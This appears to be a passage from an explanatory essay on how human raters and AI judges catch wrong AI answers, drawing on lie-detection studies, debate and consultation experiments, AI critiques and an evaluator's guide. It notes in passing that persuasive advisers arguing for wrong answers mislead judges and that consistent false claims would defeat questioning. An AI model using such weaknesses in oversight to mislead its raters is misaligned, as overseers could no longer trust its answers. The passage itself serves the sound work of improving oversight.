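Even the better courses taught signs of human lying, such as a lack of detail, but a wrong AI answer can be full of detail. Knowing the valid signs may not help much anyway. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) found in *I Told You So!* that people who knew more of these signs rated true statements as slightly more credible but were no better at spotting lies.

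In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) replaced a long course with a single instruction to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was. In two of their nine studies, they averaged people's ratings of each of 64 statements and used the averages to classify the statements as truthful or deceptive. They classified 65% to 67% correctly using ratings of detail, compared with 50% to 52% using ratings of honesty.

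The gain was smaller when they compared judges who used detail alone with judges who used four cues, including detail. Judges who used detail alone were 59% accurate, against 54% for those who used four cues. When judges also had an explicit rule for turning their rating into a verdict, the figures were 66% and 59%. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated this comparison with 549 people. With the explicit rule, accuracy was 67% using detail alone and 64% using four cues, and the data barely favoured a real difference. Without the rule, using detail alone did not improve accuracy.

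The rule appears to help people tell truths from lies. In another of the nine studies, interviewers accepted a statement as true if they rated its detail at least six out of ten, and they correctly classified 91% of truths and 67% of lies. But that study had only 44 speakers and no comparison group.

Telling raters to trust detailed AI answers would be a mistake, because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations increased people's trust without improving their judgement. An evaluator can still copy the method by using seeded items to find the one cue that best separates a particular model's right and wrong answers, and then giving raters a cut-off for it. That cue might be the model's own confidence or whether the source that an answer cites contains the claim.

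### Changing what the judge sees

Police interviewers can make a lie easier to detect by holding back evidence and revealing it gradually, so that a liar commits to a story the evidence contradicts. In *Improving professional observers' veracity judgements by tactical interviewing*, Sandham, Dando and colleagues showed 30 police officers 12 interviews each. The officers had no training in the technique, but they were right 68% of the time after interviews that used it. If they had no bias toward judging people truthful or deceptive, that is a d′ of about 0.9, more than twice the estimate for trained judges. Suspicion alone couldn't produce 68% accuracy on an even mix of truths and lies.

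An evaluator can also have the model make its answers easier to check. A history answer could include the passage that supports each date, and a calculation could show its intermediate results. This helps only if the rater checks them, because a false quotation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

Another approach gives judges a baseline for comparison, a statement by the same speaker that they know is true. In Bogaard, Nieuwkamp and Colwell's *Breaking the truth bias* (2025), laypeople with a baseline detected lies more accurately and were less inclined to believe everything, so some of the gain may have come from suspicion. Police officers stayed at chance even with a baseline.

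An earlier paper, *A comparable truth baseline improves truth/lie discrimination*, helps explain why the results vary. When researchers counted details, truths were more detailed than the speaker's baseline and lies less so. Ordinary observers given the baseline were no more accurate than those without it, so they didn't use this difference. For raters, the equivalent would be a verified answer from the same model beside the new one. A model's right and wrong answers often read alike, so the comparison would probably reveal little.

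### Arguments for both answers

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. They hoped that the truth would be easier to defend. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments that followed. In early tests, judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser that the researchers had assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that stronger advisers of this kind made judges less accurate.

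That comparison favours debate, because a real model usually argues for the answer it would give anyway, which is often right. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its own side, with weaker language models as judges, and found no consistent overall advantage for debate. Judges did better with debate when the adviser was wrong and worse when the adviser was right, so debate seems to have made them more suspicious rather than better at judging answers.

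The evidence that ordinary conversation with a model helps people also looks weaker now. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who questioned a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on factual questions if the conversation went beyond one exchange. Participants may have answered what they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy will catch fewer errors as models' knowledge grows.

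Recchia and colleagues then ran their own test with 192 people. Participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. The model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was usually right. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each option.

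Talking with the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its direct answer. On the 192 questions where that answer was wrong, participants ended up right 72 times, a catch rate of about 38%. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, about a fifth of all the wrong answers, participants had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together useful information. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would fail against a model whose false claims were consistent with one another.

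Final accuracy was 73% for people who read both arguments and 69% for those who didn't, and the arguments made no significant difference to how much people improved. But when the model was wrong, people who read both arguments were right more often (p < .001), though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. They found no matching drop in accuracy when the model was right. If accuracy on those questions was really unchanged, the whole four-point difference came from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, and the catch rate would have risen from roughly 30% to 46%.

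This is the most promising result for any AI-written aid here, but it may partly reflect general suspicion. People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer overall, with no clear sign that they held back more when it was wrong. Their final probability estimates were also less accurate.

### Time, web search and AI-written guidance

The second study by Recchia and colleagues gave people far better conditions. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

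The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. In the first of two waves of participants, the list made people significantly less accurate (72% against 74%). It made no difference in the second wave, where people could earn $15 for each correct answer. People with the list were no better at resisting GPT-4's wrong answers, and they became less confident in its right ones. Experts judged that only about 40% of the items on the lists were likely to help.

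Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. A person who finds support for one claim in a wrong answer may come to trust its conclusion. Bonus pay didn't prevent this. Researching the answers still helped somewhat, because confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones.

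These people may have caught some wrong answers, even though they scored 74% and would have scored 75% by accepting every answer. If they accepted 90% of right answers, for example, they caught about 26% of wrong ones, for a d′ of about 0.6, which would be low for 20 minutes' work per answer.

Web search seems to have helped more in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, whose participants had a d′ of about 1.2 on yes-or-no medical questions. Recchia and colleagues wrote or modified their questions so that people couldn't find the answers by searching for the exact wording. Search probably helps most when raters can find the answer stated directly on a page, and much less when they have to understand the subject to apply what they find.

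Ten people who worked without seeing GPT-4's answer averaged 73%, about the same as the others. This suggests an easy change in procedure: having raters research and answer a question before they see the model's answer. When a question has two options, a rater who answers correctly has caught any error the model made. If these people were also right 73% of the time on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, they would have caught 73% of its errors and rejected 27% of its right answers, which gives a d′ of about 1.2.

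The real figure may well be lower, because questions that a model gets wrong may be harder for people too. The ten also varied widely. Two scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. But a trial of this procedure would take no more work than the research raters already do.

Allowing more time doesn't seem to help by itself. In the second wave, people could spend longer than 20 minutes on a question, and few did.

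AI-written critiques, which point out possible flaws in an answer, help raters more directly than a list of things to look up. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues proposed having models criticise their own answers. A critique can help only if it identifies the real flaw, and Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Sinha and colleagues that models often struggled to show that subtly wrong programs were wrong, even when they could write correct ones. An evaluator should test critics on answers with known flaws, and include correct answers to measure how often the critiques lead raters to reject them.

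### Several raters

A second rater catches some errors that the first one missed, but most of the apparent gain can come from rejecting more answers overall. For example, two independent raters with the lie-detection d′ of 0.24 might each accept 90% of right answers and catch 15% of wrong ones. If either of them can reject an answer, together they catch 28% of wrong answers and accept 81% of right ones. A single rater with the same d′ who was strict enough to accept only 81% of right answers would catch 26% of wrong ones.

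Averaging graded ratings makes better use of the extra raters. If their errors are independent, d′ grows with the square root of the number of raters, so four raters would reach 0.48, and it would take 39 to reach 1.5. Shared errors limit the gain. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of raters could raise d′ only from 0.24 to 0.34. This fits Verschuere and colleagues' experiments, where honesty ratings averaged over many people still sorted statements no better than chance.

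Extra raters are most useful if they know different things. Two chemists from different specialities should catch more errors than two with the same training, and either pair should do better than a crowd who all judge answers by their tone.

### AI judges

Replacing raters with AI models would be cheaper, but models can also lean towards "true". In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had eight models judge whether the writers of 200 hotel reviews, half of them deceptive, were lying. The table shows the results for a neutral instruction, with d′ calculated from the two rates. For four of the models, the rates are derived from overall accuracy and the share of reviews the model called true.

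| Judge | Truths accepted | Lies caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 10% | about 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 33% | 1.0 |
| o3 | 75% | 59% | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 53% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95% | 10% | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 44% | 0.2 |
| People, other lie-detection studies | 61% | 48% | 0.24 |

Barkett and colleagues stress that models trained to reason step by step, such as o3, called fewer reviews true on average than the other models did (59% against 71%). Much of the difference in lies caught comes from how readily each model calls a review true. GPT-4.1 caught only 10% of lies and o3 caught 59%, but the two were about equally good at telling lies from truths. An evaluator who asked GPT-4.1 for a graded score and set a stricter cut-off for calling a review true might have caught many more lies.

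Changing the instruction to mention that a review might be deceptive had mixed effects. With the new instruction, o3 caught 75% of lies and still accepted 74% of truths. Claude 3.5 Haiku caught 43% of lies, but the share of truths it accepted fell from 92% to 74%, so it judged more reviews to be lies without getting better at telling lies from truths. With 100 reviews of each kind, chance could account for part of either model's change.

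Most of these models beat the human average, but the people in the last row judged different statements. The reviews come from a dataset published in 2011, which the models may have seen in training. On another set of statements, Markowitz and Levine's AI judges were only about 55% accurate. The models are also more than a year old. Detecting a fake review also differs from finding an error in a chemistry answer. The experiment is a reason to measure both of an AI judge's pass rates before relying on it, as with a human rater. An AI judge may also miss the same errors as the model it judges, particularly if the two had similar training.

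### Choosing and testing an aid

The fairest way to test an aid is to randomly assign raters to work with or without it, on seeded items from the same model, and compare the two groups' d′.

Small gains take many judgements to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in d′ from 0.24 to 0.43, about what lie-detection training achieves, each group would need roughly 1,400 independent judgements of right answers and 1,400 of wrong ones. Detecting a rise to 0.9 would take only about 120 of each. It therefore makes sense to start with aids that could make a large difference, which are mostly those that let raters check the answer.

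The guide below applies this to common rating tasks. The suggested aids are starting points for a trial, since few have been tested directly with raters judging current models.

| Task | Is unaided rating defensible? | Aid to try first | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging tone, style or personal preference | Yes, if nobody treats the ratings as evidence of correctness | None | Ratings stay similar when other raters repeat the work |
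| Facts or sums that raters know or can redo | Yes, if seeded items show a high enough catch rate | Raters answer before they see the model's answer | Higher d′ than raters who see the model's answer first |
| Facts that a reliable page states directly | No | Web search, with a supporting passage for each claim | Higher d′, and less confidence in seeded errors after the search than before it |
| Questions about a long document | No | The document, enough time to read it, and page references | Higher d′ on errors that contradict the document |
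| Computer code | No | A test suite that the rater didn't write | More rejections of faulty programs that pass simple tests, without more rejections of correct ones |
| Specialist reasoning | No, for raters from outside the field | Specialists on a smaller sample, then a trial of two-sided arguments | Raters identify the flaw that experts marked, and reject no more right answers |
| More answers than people can check | No | An AI judge with a measured cut-off, and experts on a random sample | Both pass rates hold up on each new model, and the judge's estimate agrees with the experts' sample |
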